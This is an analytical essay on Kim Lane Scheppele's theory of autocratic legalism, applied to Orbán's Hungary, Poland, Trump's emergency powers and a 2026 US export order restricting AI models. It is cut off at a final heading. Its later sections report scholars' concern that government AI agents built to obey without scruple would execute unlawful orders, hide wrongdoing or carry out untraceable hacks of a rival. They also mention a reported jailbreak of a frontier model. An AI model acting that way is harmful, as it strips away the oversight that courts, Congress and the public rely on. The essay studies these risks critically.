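# Kim Lane Scheppele's autocratic legalism and executive power in the age of AI

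## What Scheppele means by autocratic legalism

Autocratic legalism is a term from comparative constitutional law for one way elected leaders escape limits on their power. They win an election, treat the win as a mandate, and change the law and the constitution by the proper procedure until little can stop them. Kim Lane Scheppele, a professor of sociology and international affairs at Princeton University, gave the term its current meaning. She has studied Hungary for decades and based the idea mainly on the government of Viktor Orbán, the country's prime minister from 2010 to 2026.

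### The definition

In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele (2018) applies the term to leaders who put an electoral mandate, together with constitutional and legal change, "in the service of an illiberal agenda". The mandate distinguishes them from generals who seize power, and the reliance on legal change from rulers who ignore the courts or send in the police. The definition depends most on the agenda, which is also the hardest part to observe.

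Scheppele uses "liberal" to mean a commitment to individual dignity and liberty and to limited, accountable public power, not a position on the left or right. Her legalistic autocrats include Orbán and Poland's Jarosław Kaczyński on the right, and Venezuela's Hugo Chávez and Ecuador's Rafael Correa on the left. They share an ambition to monopolize power and use legal tools to pursue it. A leader who does this counts as a legalistic autocrat even if voters or judges intervene in time to prevent it.

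Scheppele contrasts two standards for judging a law. Under legalism, a law is acceptable if the legislature enacted it by the proper procedure, whatever its content. Liberal constitutionalism also requires the state to protect individual dignity and liberty, and it subjects every public power to binding legal checks, so that leaders stay within the law and leave office when majorities shift. If a parliament votes by the required majority to lower the retirement age for judges, the law meets the legalist standard. A liberal constitutionalist would also ask who will replace the judges and whether the courts can still rule against the government. A constitutional court would normally settle that, which is one reason some of these leaders disable it first.

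Scheppele's first warning sign is therefore an elected leader's "concerted and sustained attack" on the institutions that check him or the rules that hold him to account, even if he acts in the name of his voters. She wants an early sign because the familiar ones are missing. There are no tanks in the streets and, as a rule, no state of emergency. Opponents lose their jobs but seldom go to prison for long. A critical newspaper loses its advertising, and then a friend of the government buys it. A few small papers and weak parties survive, and the leader can point to them as proof of tolerance.

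The phrase comes from the political scientist Javier Corrales, who used it in 2015 to describe Chávez's rule in Venezuela. Corrales wrote of the "use, abuse and non-use" of law. In his account, Chávez had parliament pass laws that gave him new powers, twisted the interpretation of existing laws, and didn't enforce laws that stood in his way. Scheppele calls her usage compatible with his, but she emphasizes the deliberate making of new law. This difference matters because a court can hold that an official misread or ignored a statute, but it has far fewer grounds to reject a new statute, and fewer still to reject a constitutional amendment. Fabio de Sa e Silva, a scholar of law and society, credits Scheppele with developing Corrales's idea and popularizing it in that field.

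Several related terms overlap with Scheppele's. David Landau's "abusive constitutionalism" is the use of constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state less democratic, so it leaves out the ordinary statutes that are central to Scheppele's cases. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) use "constitutional retrogression" for gradual erosion, as opposed to sudden collapse. Their term describes the course of the decline, while Scheppele's describes the method. Nancy Bermeo's "executive aggrandizement" is the closest to Scheppele's term, since it covers elected executives who weaken the checks on them one by one, but it does not require an illiberal agenda. Mark Tushnet's "constitutional hardball" means moves that follow the letter of a constitution but break the unwritten understandings around it. Some democrats play hardball too, but in Scheppele's view someone who does so becomes a legalistic autocrat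 when he undermines the entrenched checks on the executive.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2014

In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in parliament with 53 percent of the vote, under an election law he had not yet rewritten. The parliament has a single chamber, and the constitution of the time allowed it to amend any provision by one two-thirds vote. Orbán inherited the rules that turned a narrow majority of votes into the power to remake the state, which fits Scheppele's wider claim that legalistic autocrats exploit weaknesses already present in a constitution.

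Fidesz used its majority to pass thousands of pages of new law and a new constitution, which no other party supported. It also changed parliamentary procedure so that opposition members could neither speak on the floor nor offer amendments. Early on, the government added seats to the Constitutional Court and filled them with its own choices. At the same time, it let individuals bring complaints to the court about violations of their rights, which would plausibly require more judges. Critics could not easily tell whether the government was packing the court or supporting an overworked institution. Within three years, Fidesz controlled the court.

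The government used a different technique on the ordinary courts. Hungarian judges rise by seniority, as civil servants do, so the oldest judges tend to run the courts. The government lowered the retirement age, to 62 according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), which opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. These posts matter because a court president can decide which judge hears which case. The Constitutional Court, in the last period of its independence, held the change unconstitutional but gave the dismissed judges no meaningful relief. The Court of Justice of the European Union also found it unlawful in 2012. A year later, Human Rights Watch notes, Fidesz lifted the age limit so that five of its preferred constitutional judges could stay.

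Orbán also gave his appointees terms longer than the life of a parliament, so that they would outlast a lost election. Fidesz then redrew every electoral district in the country and changed how votes turn into seats. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority even though its share of the vote fell. International monitors concluded that the governing party had enjoyed an "undue advantage", citing campaign rules, biased media coverage and a blurred line between party and state.

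### Poland, without the supermajority

Kaczyński's party, Law and Justice, came to power in Poland in 2015 without enough seats to amend the constitution. Like Fidesz, it started with the constitutional court, called the Constitutional Tribunal, and fought over the appointment of its judges. In summer 2017 it turned to the ordinary judiciary with three bills, including one to let the justice minister dismiss the presidents of the lower courts within six months. After large protests, the president vetoed two of the bills.

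Poland fits the definition less well than Hungary. In a 2026 interview, Gultasli's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele says that Law and Justice put its judges on the Tribunal unlawfully and captured it by "brute force". If so, the party turned to legal means only after it had illegally disabled the court that could have struck down its later laws. Scheppele does not draw this conclusion, but her account suggests that a leader needs either a constitutional majority or a captured court before he or she can consolidate power through ordinary legislation.

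### When each rule comes from a sound democracy

The hardest objection to the concept comes from the governments it describes, which argue that every rule they adopt already exists in some respectable democracy. Poland told the European Union that it had borrowed its judicial reforms from another member state. Scheppele concedes that this is partly true. In Germany, too, the justice minister presides over appointments to all the high courts except the constitutional court. But the German process includes wide consultation and careful vetting to keep politics out, and the Polish bills omitted those safeguards.

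Her fullest example concerns elections. American politicians gerrymander, drawing district boundaries to favour their own party, yet few people conclude that the United States is not a democracy. Each of the fifty states has its own process for drawing the maps, districts must have nearly equal populations, and courts review at least the worst cases. Germany lets district populations vary by up to 15 percent above or below the average, which does little harm because party-list seats bring the overall result into line with the national vote. If a country combined American gerrymandering with Germany's uneven districts but left out the safeguards that accompany each, a party could steal an election using only rules with democratic precedents. In 2013 Scheppele had called the product of such borrowing a Frankenstate, meaning a state assembled from rules that are acceptable in their home countries,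 and would each pass a checklist of good governance, but together remove accountability.

An observer can use this reply, up to a point, without already knowing what the leader intends. For each borrowed rule, the observer can look up what restrained it in its home country and check whether the borrower adopted that restraint too. For election law, this is partly a matter of comparing numbers. German limits allow the largest district to be about 1.35 times the size of the smallest. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) reports that Hungary has rural districts with as few as 30,000 voters and urban ones with as many as 90,000, a ratio of three to one, which is well above the German limit.

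Dangerous combinations of rules are harder to recognize in the courts, because there is no agreed measure of how much consultation makes a minister's role in appointments safe. Even a dangerous combination doesn't prove that a leader is a legalistic autocrat. Franklin Roosevelt tried to pack the US Supreme Court in 1937 and presented the plan as help for an ageing bench. Scheppele treats the episode as a real parallel and says he failed because the American system had more points at which others could block him. But her definition also requires an illiberal aim, which an outsider can only infer from a series of changes that all loosen the limits on the same office. That pattern takes time to emerge, and in Hungary most of the changes were complete within three years. The Frankenstate argument therefore works better as a reason for suspicion than as a diagnosis.

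De Sa e Silva would broaden the concept. In *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, on the IACL Blog, he argues that earlier work looked too narrowly at the loss of constitutionalism's liberal content and dismissed the religious, nationalist and gendered parts of these leaders' programmes as vote-winning rhetoric. He says that in some cases ideology matters more than the leader, and the goal is to remake society as well as the state. Scheppele replies that one should distinguish promoting an ideology from using law to build an autocracy. De Sa e Silva also discusses Corrales and Scheppele together in his 2023 review essay *Good Bye, Liberal-Legal Democracy!*, and has written about a research group that scholars from Brazil and elsewhere formed in 2019 to study autocratic legalism in more countries.

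De Sa e Silva's proposal would help explain why such projects outlive their founders. It would also make it easier to mistake a conservative programme for an autocratic one. For example, Scheppele expected Hungary's next government to continue many of Orbán's policies on immigration and the family while dismantling his control of the state.

### Orbán's defeat and the problem of repair

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, a lawyer who had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years before breaking with it in 2024. Magyar's party, Tisza, won 71 percent of the 199 seats, or about 141. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, a commentary on Magyar's victory, points out that the result closely mirrors that of 2022, when Fidesz won 67.8 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, the same share that gave Tisza its supermajority.

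Scheppele's explanation starts from that symmetry. Orbán had weighted the system towards the countryside, where his support was strongest, but any party that won enough rural districts would collect the bonus seats. Opposition parties had rarely campaigned outside the cities. Magyar spent two years in the villages, and on the election-night count he won 93 of the 106 districts, against Orbán's 88 in 2022. In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy*, she adds that inflation had run at 17 to 20 percent after the pandemic, that Fidesz's corruption had become plain to voters, and that the left and liberal parties stood aside. In 2018 she had warned that crowds who cheer a legalistic autocrat will find him impossible to remove once he has destroyed the constitutional system. Hungarians removed Orbán under rules he wrote for himself,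 but the same essay allowed that such leaders can fail, so the result counts against the warning more than against the definition.

Removing Orbán left his appointees in place, as Scheppele (2026) describes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, could refer laws and amendments to the Constitutional Court. Only five of the court's fifteen judges would finish their terms within four years. Parliament could not pass a budget without the consent of the Fiscal Council, whose three members were all Orbán appointees. If Parliament missed the 31 March budget deadline, the president could dissolve it and call new elections.

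Poland shows what can happen when a new government lacks the votes to clear such obstacles. A coalition under Donald Tusk narrowly defeated Law and Justice in 2023, but the presidency stayed with an ally of the old government and the Tribunal stayed packed. Adam Bodnar, the justice minister, proposed keeping the judges who had come up through the normal career, returning those Law and Justice had promoted to their old positions, and removing those it had brought in from outside. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected. The government has also refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, which keeps them from taking effect. Scheppele says this is neither elegant nor legal. She sees only modest gains three years into the government's four-year term.

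She also cites Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr, who found that over the past thirty years, 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture suffered another autocratic episode within five years. For Scheppele this is a reason to move fast. The figure shows that relapse is common, but not that rougher methods would have prevented it. In Poland, Brazil and the United States, the recent cases she compares with Hungary, the winners had narrow margins and could not have tried such methods.

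Magyar was able to amend the constitution, and he did. The first amendment, in June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office over a lifetime. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, reports that the limit applies retroactively and so bars Orbán from returning. A second, much larger amendment, the 17th to Orbán's constitution, ended Sulyok's term and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them by Scheppele's count and five by Fidesz's. Scheppele had expected Sulyok to obstruct, but he signed the amendment on 18 July. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he respected the letter of the law and had no choice. His reasoning is a very pure form of legalism, and this time legalism helped to remove one of Orbán's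 own appointees.

Scheppele's first warning sign, taken alone, would also apply to Magyar, because he relied on his mandate to attack two institutions that could check him. This is an inference from her test, but Human Rights Watch comes close to it when it compares the new retirement age to the one Fidesz imposed in 2011. Human Rights Watch also objected that the public had only five days to comment and that the government had not used the existing impeachment procedure. Scheppele answers that impeachment would have ended at the packed Constitutional Court. But she told Gultasli that Magyar could step into the driver's seat of the convoy Orbán built and become the next dictator.

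Scheppele therefore has to explain how repairing the rule of law differs from imitating the autocrats, and her two answers are in tension. In the interview with Gultasli, she appeals to "the rule of law writ large", also the title of her 2025 chapter. Hungary is bound by European law as well as its own, so she argues that a government that breaks national laws designed to keep an autocrat's people in place, in order to meet European standards, is resolving a conflict between two bodies of law. The European standards also limit what it may do next. On Democracy Paradox, however, she calls removing the old appointees a "rule of law violation" and defends it mainly on political grounds, saying that governments that leave them in place do not last. The second answer is more candid. European law offers uncertain support for the removals, since the EU's own court rejected Fidesz's lowered retirement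 age for judges, although that case concerned a different age and a different set of judges.

Scheppele also tests whether the new rules bind the people who wrote them. This test is more useful than the 2018 definition because an observer can apply it without guessing at Magyar's intentions. The eight-year limit applies to Magyar. The 17th Amendment shortens the terms of several powerful officials and reduces the number of laws that only a two-thirds majority can change, so a later government could undo his policies by ordinary vote. Scheppele also wanted judicial review of the new authority that will recover stolen public money, a president from outside party politics, and a proportional election law that would prevent any party, including Tisza, from winning another supermajority. These were still unresolved in mid-2026.

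Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission whether his removal was constitutional. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the commission planned an urgent opinion but postponed it, and that Magyar's government has since added its own questions about drafting a new constitution. The commission is due to adopt its opinion at its session on 11 and 12 December 2026.

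## Emergency powers and rule by executive order

Scheppele wrote in 2018 that the new autocrats do not declare a state of emergency as a first resort. Orbán declared one in March 2020, and his government ruled by emergency decree for most of the next six years. In the United States, Donald Trump has governed since January 2025 largely through powers that Congress reserved for emergencies and through executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to the executive branch. Scheppele built her concept on governments that pass new laws, so applying it to either case requires some argument.

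### Hungary's emergency decrees

The Hungarian constitution provides for six kinds of special legal order. Orbán used one of them, the state of danger, which lets the government issue decrees that override acts of Parliament. His government declared it in response to the coronavirus on 11 March 2020, in Government Decree 40/2020. The legal basis was shaky because the constitutional clause did not mention epidemics. Emergency decrees expired after fifteen days unless Parliament approved them.

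The government therefore asked Parliament for a law that would get round the fifteen-day limit. The opposition refused the four-fifths vote needed to rush the bill through, but passing it required only two-thirds, which Fidesz had. It passed on 30 March. In *Hungary's Enabling Act*, Uitz (2020) describes the law as granting unfettered law-making power for an indefinite period. She adds that its formal provisions for parliamentary and judicial oversight helped the government fend off criticism.

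Just before the vote, Scheppele wrote on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2020) that Hungary's emergency bill would give Orbán "dictatorial powers under cover of declaring a state of emergency". But Věra Jourová, the European Commission vice-president responsible for the rule of law, told Euronews in April that the Hungarian law was so far comparable with other emergency laws in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Don't Be Fooled by Autocrats!* (2020) criticized her for the comparison. Poland had defended its judicial reforms in much the same way.

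The government ended the state of danger in June 2020, sooner than most of Europe, a minister boasted. In *From Emergency to Disaster*, Halmai, Mészáros and Scheppele were unimpressed by the two bills that ended it, which also created a new legal framework for handling the pandemic. The government declared a state of danger again in November, and Parliament then authorized 90 days of government by decree, although a separate "medical state of emergency" already gave the cabinet very broad legislative power, as Kazai points out in *Power Grab in Times of Emergency*. In May 2022 the government declared a new state of danger over the war in Ukraine. Parliament kept extending it, later by 180 days at a time, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights group, called the extensions "a routine exercise".

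In *Government by Decree*, Horváth (2026) counts more than 1,000 emergency decrees since March 2020, which overrode more than 200 laws for varying periods. The constitution required each decree to address the emergency at hand, but more than a hundred had no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war.

Classifying these decrees as autocratic legalism is an inference from Scheppele's definition, but their timing is consistent with it. In a footnote to the 2018 essay, she observed that emergencies in Turkey, Venezuela and Hungary, which had declared one over migration in 2015, came late in the consolidation of power. The state of danger came ten years after Orbán took office, when he already controlled the Constitutional Court and had the votes to pass any of the decrees as a statute. The decrees let him act faster and avoid defending each measure in Parliament. Later constitutional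 amendments required Parliament to authorize decrees that override its acts, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee calls this safeguard "largely illusory" when the government has a stable two-thirds majority.

The legality of the decrees is harder to reconcile with Scheppele's concept. Her typical autocrat changes the rules before acting, but a government that stretches a constitutional clause to cover an epidemic, and then issues decrees unrelated to the emergency, is breaking its own rules. Still, Orbán could ignore these limits because he had already captured the court that should have enforced them, and had done so by mostly legal means. The decrees extend her concept to a later stage, in which a leader who has disabled the checks on his power can be less careful about legal form.

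Emergency decrees were less useful for entrenching anything, because they lapse when the emergency ends. At least 160 were still in force when Orbán lost the 2026 election. According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), his successor, Magyar, asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger to 31 May to avoid legal chaos, but it declined. At its first sitting, on 9 May, the new parliament turned emergency decrees into statute, and the law took effect on 14 May as the state of danger ended. It kept the subsidized fuel price, a cap on profit margins and some of the simplified administrative procedures, giving these measures a firmer legal basis than they had under Orbán. DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) describes the law as preserving useful rules while restoring the normal hierarchy of law.

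### Trump's orders and emergencies

Farrier (2026) counts 225 executive orders, 114 proclamations and 10 new national emergencies between Trump's inauguration and the end of December 2025 in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*. She estimates that there were about 600 legal challenges. Scheppele gives a higher figure for executive orders, "something like 325" in the first year, on the Knight First Amendment Institute's podcast *Lawyering Without Law*.

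The government's numbering supports Farrier. Executive orders are numbered consecutively, and Trump's inauguration-day order on birthright citizenship is number 14160. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, gives the number of Trump's June 2026 AI order as 14409. Trump therefore issued only about 250 orders in more than sixteen months. Scheppele may have been remembering the combined total of orders and proclamations, which Farrier puts at 339.

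American law makes it easy for a president to declare an emergency and hard for Congress to end one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, and a declaration can give the president up to 150 statutory powers. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down that kind of vote in an immigration case, so Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto. It tried to override one in 2019 and fell short. Scheppele's theory predicts that an aspiring autocrat would use this weakness, even though no aspiring autocrat designed it.

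Scheppele applies the concept to Trump's second term partly because it resembles Orbán's rule in Hungary. Trump won a free and fair election, as Orbán did in 2010. Orbán began by cutting state money for groups likely to oppose him, then suspended civil service protections so that he could dismiss public employees in large numbers and hire his own people. Scheppele sees the same two steps in Trump's first months. She also thinks Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a new administration, draws on close study of Hungary.

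Scheppele's case also concerns the courts. Trump's orders often conflict with existing statutes or with the prevailing reading of the Constitution, and his administration defends them before a Supreme Court whose membership he changed in his first term. If the Court accepts the orders, she says, Americans will find themselves "with a new Constitution". On this account, the Court would approve Trump's changes as a two-thirds majority approved Orbán's, but only after Trump had acted. Scheppele says on the podcast that autocrats of this kind change the law "usually in illegal fashion". This description is looser than her 2018 definition and fits the American case better than the Hungarian one.

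However, executive orders are much easier to undo than constitutions, and an order that a judge blocks or the next president revokes does not entrench the president who issued it. By Scheppele's own estimate, 150 to 160 injunctions against the administration were still in force when she spoke, and lawsuits had restored 80 percent of the large science grants cut in early 2025. Later presidents can revoke the orders that courts uphold or never block. Each president since Obama has reversed his predecessor's policy on transgender people in the military, and Trump has done so twice.

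This objection is more accurate about the orders than about their effects. By late December 2025 the administration had filed 32 emergency applications with the Supreme Court, and Farrier reports that it won at least partly in 23 decisions. The Court let the Department of Education carry out mass layoffs during the litigation, and a later president who revokes the underlying order will not automatically get the staff back. The Court also stopped lower courts from issuing injunctions that protect everyone in the country.

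But the next president inherits these rulings too. The unitary executive theory, which the administration uses to justify dismissing officials whom Congress had protected, holds that the president must control all executive power. At a hearing in January 2026, Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted that a victory for the administration would let a later president fire Trump's own appointees. Orbán, by contrast, made his appointees hard to remove. The American changes strengthen any president, so they would entrench Trump's party only if it could also keep its opponents from winning elections. Trump can still fit Scheppele's definition of autocratic legalism, which does not require success, but weak entrenchment makes the comparison with Hungary after 2010 less close than she suggests.

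### AI and the permanent emergency

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in his October 2025 lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could remove the main limit on emergency power (Rozenshtein, 2025). He presents this as one of five ways AI will concentrate authority in the White House. He starts from Arthur Schlesinger's 1973 book on the "imperial presidency", and connecting his argument to Scheppele's work is an inference. Orbán had to ask Parliament for each renewal of his powers, but if Rozenshtein is right, an American president could have lasting emergency authority without a new law or a captured legislature.

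Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, Rozenshtein writes. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the internment of Japanese Americans and Trump's first-term travel ban. Rozenshtein acknowledges exceptions, including *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case, and *Hamdi* and *Boumediene*, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. But judges seldom stepped in, he argues, and emergency power stayed limited because wars and crises were rare and came to an end.

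AI breaks that pattern, in his view, because it helps attackers more than defenders. Foreign adversaries can find weaknesses and automate attacks at a previously impossible scale, so the threat never recedes. He imagines an attack on the power grid or the banks. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in two days, but the monitoring continues, ready for the next emergency. Congress is too slow to react, and secrecy prevents it from learning the details.

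The claim about judicial deference is too broad, because how far judges defer depends a good deal on what Congress has said. In *Youngstown* the Court stopped Harry Truman from taking over the steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had considered granting that power and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's approval and weakest when defying it, with a "zone of twilight" where Congress has been silent. In 1981 the Court upheld Jimmy Carter's actions in such a case.

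Trump declared that trade deficits were an emergency and imposed worldwide tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which no president had used for tariffs before. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress delegates tariff powers "in explicit terms and subject to strict limits". Two months earlier the Court had refused, also six to three, to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit over the deployment continued, because the government had not identified a law that allowed it.

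Rozenshtein spoke before either decision. Together, the two decisions suggest that the current Supreme Court will check whether a statute grants the power a president claims, even when he invokes an emergency. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a judge could accept that the attack on the grid was an emergency and still ask which law permits the monitoring of all network traffic. But the tariff ruling also shows that a president can lose in court and give up little. The worldwide tariffs had been in place for about ten months because appeals judges had put the earlier rulings against them on hold. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced new tariffs under a different law, the Trade Act of 1974.

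Rozenshtein's claim that emergencies used to end is weaker, and he gives evidence against it himself. More than 40 national emergencies are still in effect, as is the military authorization that Congress passed after the 2001 attacks. Emergency powers often outlasted the crises that prompted them, and they were becoming permanent well before AI, through statutes that make a declaration hard to terminate. AI could still make a difference by posing a threat that the public and the courts continue to take seriously, unlike a decades-old trade deficit. That depends on attackers keeping their advantage, and Rozenshtein offers little evidence that they will.

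### The export-control order of June 2026

Eight months after the lecture, the government restricted access to two AI models on security grounds. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the American AI company Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

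The government's reason was a security flaw. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

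Commerce did not declare an emergency. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this authority was sufficient. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, but a person who types a question into Fable never sees its code or weights, the numbers that make up the model. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

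The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026). The government dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and both models were available again by 1 July. The reversal came only a week after the lawsuit, so the courts had little chance to settle whether the order was lawful.

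None of these commentators discusses whether the order is autocratic legalism, and on its own it meets only part of Scheppele's definition. An elected administration used a legal instrument to gain control over something it had not controlled before. But it only reinterpreted existing law, which is closer to Corrales's "abuse" of law than to the new legislation Scheppele emphasizes. The order targeted a private company, did not change the courts, elections or Congress, and lasted less than three weeks.

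The evidence of an illiberal purpose is mixed. Any government might act quickly against a model it believed could produce cyber weapons, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a very critical article from the liberal Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also described a broader aim than repairing a security flaw when he said afterwards that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

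The events after the order are more relevant to Scheppele's concept than the order itself. Trump's AI order of 2 June had set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models and said that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute authorizing them. Yet on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner calls this de facto licensing, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

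Conner wrote in Lawfare that by mid-October the government had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. In his article for the think tank, he imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did. Scheppele could compare Hungary's borrowed rules with their foreign originals because the rules were public, but nobody outside the government and the companies involved can examine unpublished rules this way. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever a president restricts a model, and Rozenshtein called in June for a statute with "meaningful standards and a defined process".

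## AI systems that do the work of officials

The June 2026 order restricted AI models that a company offered to the public. Governments also use such models for their own work. Some legal scholars think this could remove a check on the executive that few constitutions mention, which is that a president needs many people to carry out his orders and some of them may not cooperate.

### Officials as a check

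Officials can refuse an order, delay it, leak it or resign over it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, give several reasons why American officials sometimes do. The law protects them from punishment for refusing an illegal order, and they may face prosecution under a later president if they obey one. They also have their own moral and political views. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up.

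Much of this check is practical. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues that civil servants owe their independence less to formal authority than to their numbers, because no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen".

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer, could do a growing share of officials' work. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect such agents to fear prosecution or have scruples. They expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, the government will optimize its agents to obey their superiors and ultimately the president. He would then control far more of what the government does, using legal authority he already had.

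This differs from Scheppele's script, which works by changing the law. Orbán had to lower the judges' retirement age before he could replace them, and then he had to find loyal judges. A president who replaces officials with software that follows orders may not need a new law or loyal recruits. None of the three scholars discusses autocratic legalism, and this change would not meet Scheppele's 2018 definition of it because it involves no legal reform. It would also be easy to miss, because buying software looks like routine administration, while her first warning sign is an open attack on the institutions that check a leader.

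### What else would change

O'Keefe and colleagues expect wrongdoing to be exposed less often, as well as refused less often, when AI systems do the work of officials. The government will build its systems to keep secrets, so officials may give them the most controversial tasks. AI agents could also finish an unlawful action before a judge can stop it. The victims would then have to seek compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government. And if an agent hacked a rival politician, investigators might be unable to trace the hack to the government.

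How much refusal would disappear depends partly on who supplies the systems. Commercial models already decline some requests, but the developers choose which ones. Rozenshtein points out that Meta cannot stop the government from using its Llama models, because anyone can download and run them. The prediction about exposure is less certain, because software can keep detailed logs, which might give investigators better evidence than an official's memory if someone outside the executive can read them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to report abuses to Congress automatically, but leave the question open.

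Acting before the courts can respond is already a familiar tactic. In a February 2025 interview with Democracy Now!, Scheppele compared government to an aquarium. Once a leader has used a blender to turn it into fish soup, she said, no court can restore the fish. She was describing how Trump's appointees dismantled agencies in weeks. If AI agents could do similar damage in hours, even an emergency injunction might come too late.

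### Rozenshtein's other four mechanisms

Besides emergency power, the five mechanisms in Rozenshtein's lecture include full enforcement of the law. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and far more regulations, and officials pursue only a fraction of the violations. The Supreme Court presumes that judges cannot review decisions not to enforce, partly because agencies have limited resources. Rozenshtein imagines a system at the Department of Homeland Security that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each one. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would make the law more severe without Congress amending it.

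Even after finding a violation, the government would still need officers to make arrests and judges to hear cases. A leader with illiberal aims might also prefer not to enforce the law against everyone. A complete list of violations would let him choose which opponents to prosecute, and each prosecution would be valid on its own.

Rozenshtein also expects presidents to use AI for mass persuasion. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and AI makes personalized messages very cheap to produce. In his scenario, set during a presidential scandal in 2027, a parent in Ohio reads that a congressional investigation threatens police funding, while a law student next door reads that it violates due process. The White House also persuades social media companies to bury news of the hearings. He overstates the legal freedom a president would have here. In *National Rifle Association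 v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Officials may still try to persuade companies, and a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to refuse.

In national security, Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI that nobody can fully explain, used by agencies that work in secret. In his scenario, a foreign system probes the electrical grid before dawn. Within three minutes, an American system retaliates and disables the attacker's air defences. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders hear later that day. This would weaken Congress, but the president has lost control too. Whoever wrote the rules for automatic retaliation made the real decision, so the example fits poorly with Rozenshtein's thesis that AI concentrates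 power in the White House.

His last mechanism addresses that problem of control. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would have to check their memos and recommendations against it. The president could then have an "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic food labels without having thought about them. White House staff would show him a sample of the decisions and correct the model when he disagreed.

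The law professor Jack Goldsmith questioned whether this could work when he interviewed Rozenshtein in December 2025 for *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He raised the example of a second American strike on a boat that September, during the campaign against alleged Venezuelan drug smugglers. Trump had said he would not have wanted the strike, but Rozenshtein thought he would have ordered it if he expected no bad publicity. A model trained on Trump's statements would be subject to the same uncertainty about what he wants. Rozenshtein replied that the system would only have to predict the president's wishes better than his human subordinates do, and would matter most in obscure decisions that no political appointee is watching. This claim is more modest than the lecture's and easier to believe. Goldsmith also worried about losing deliberation, since debate between agencies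 can bring up facts the president didn't know.

### The Supreme Court's removal ruling

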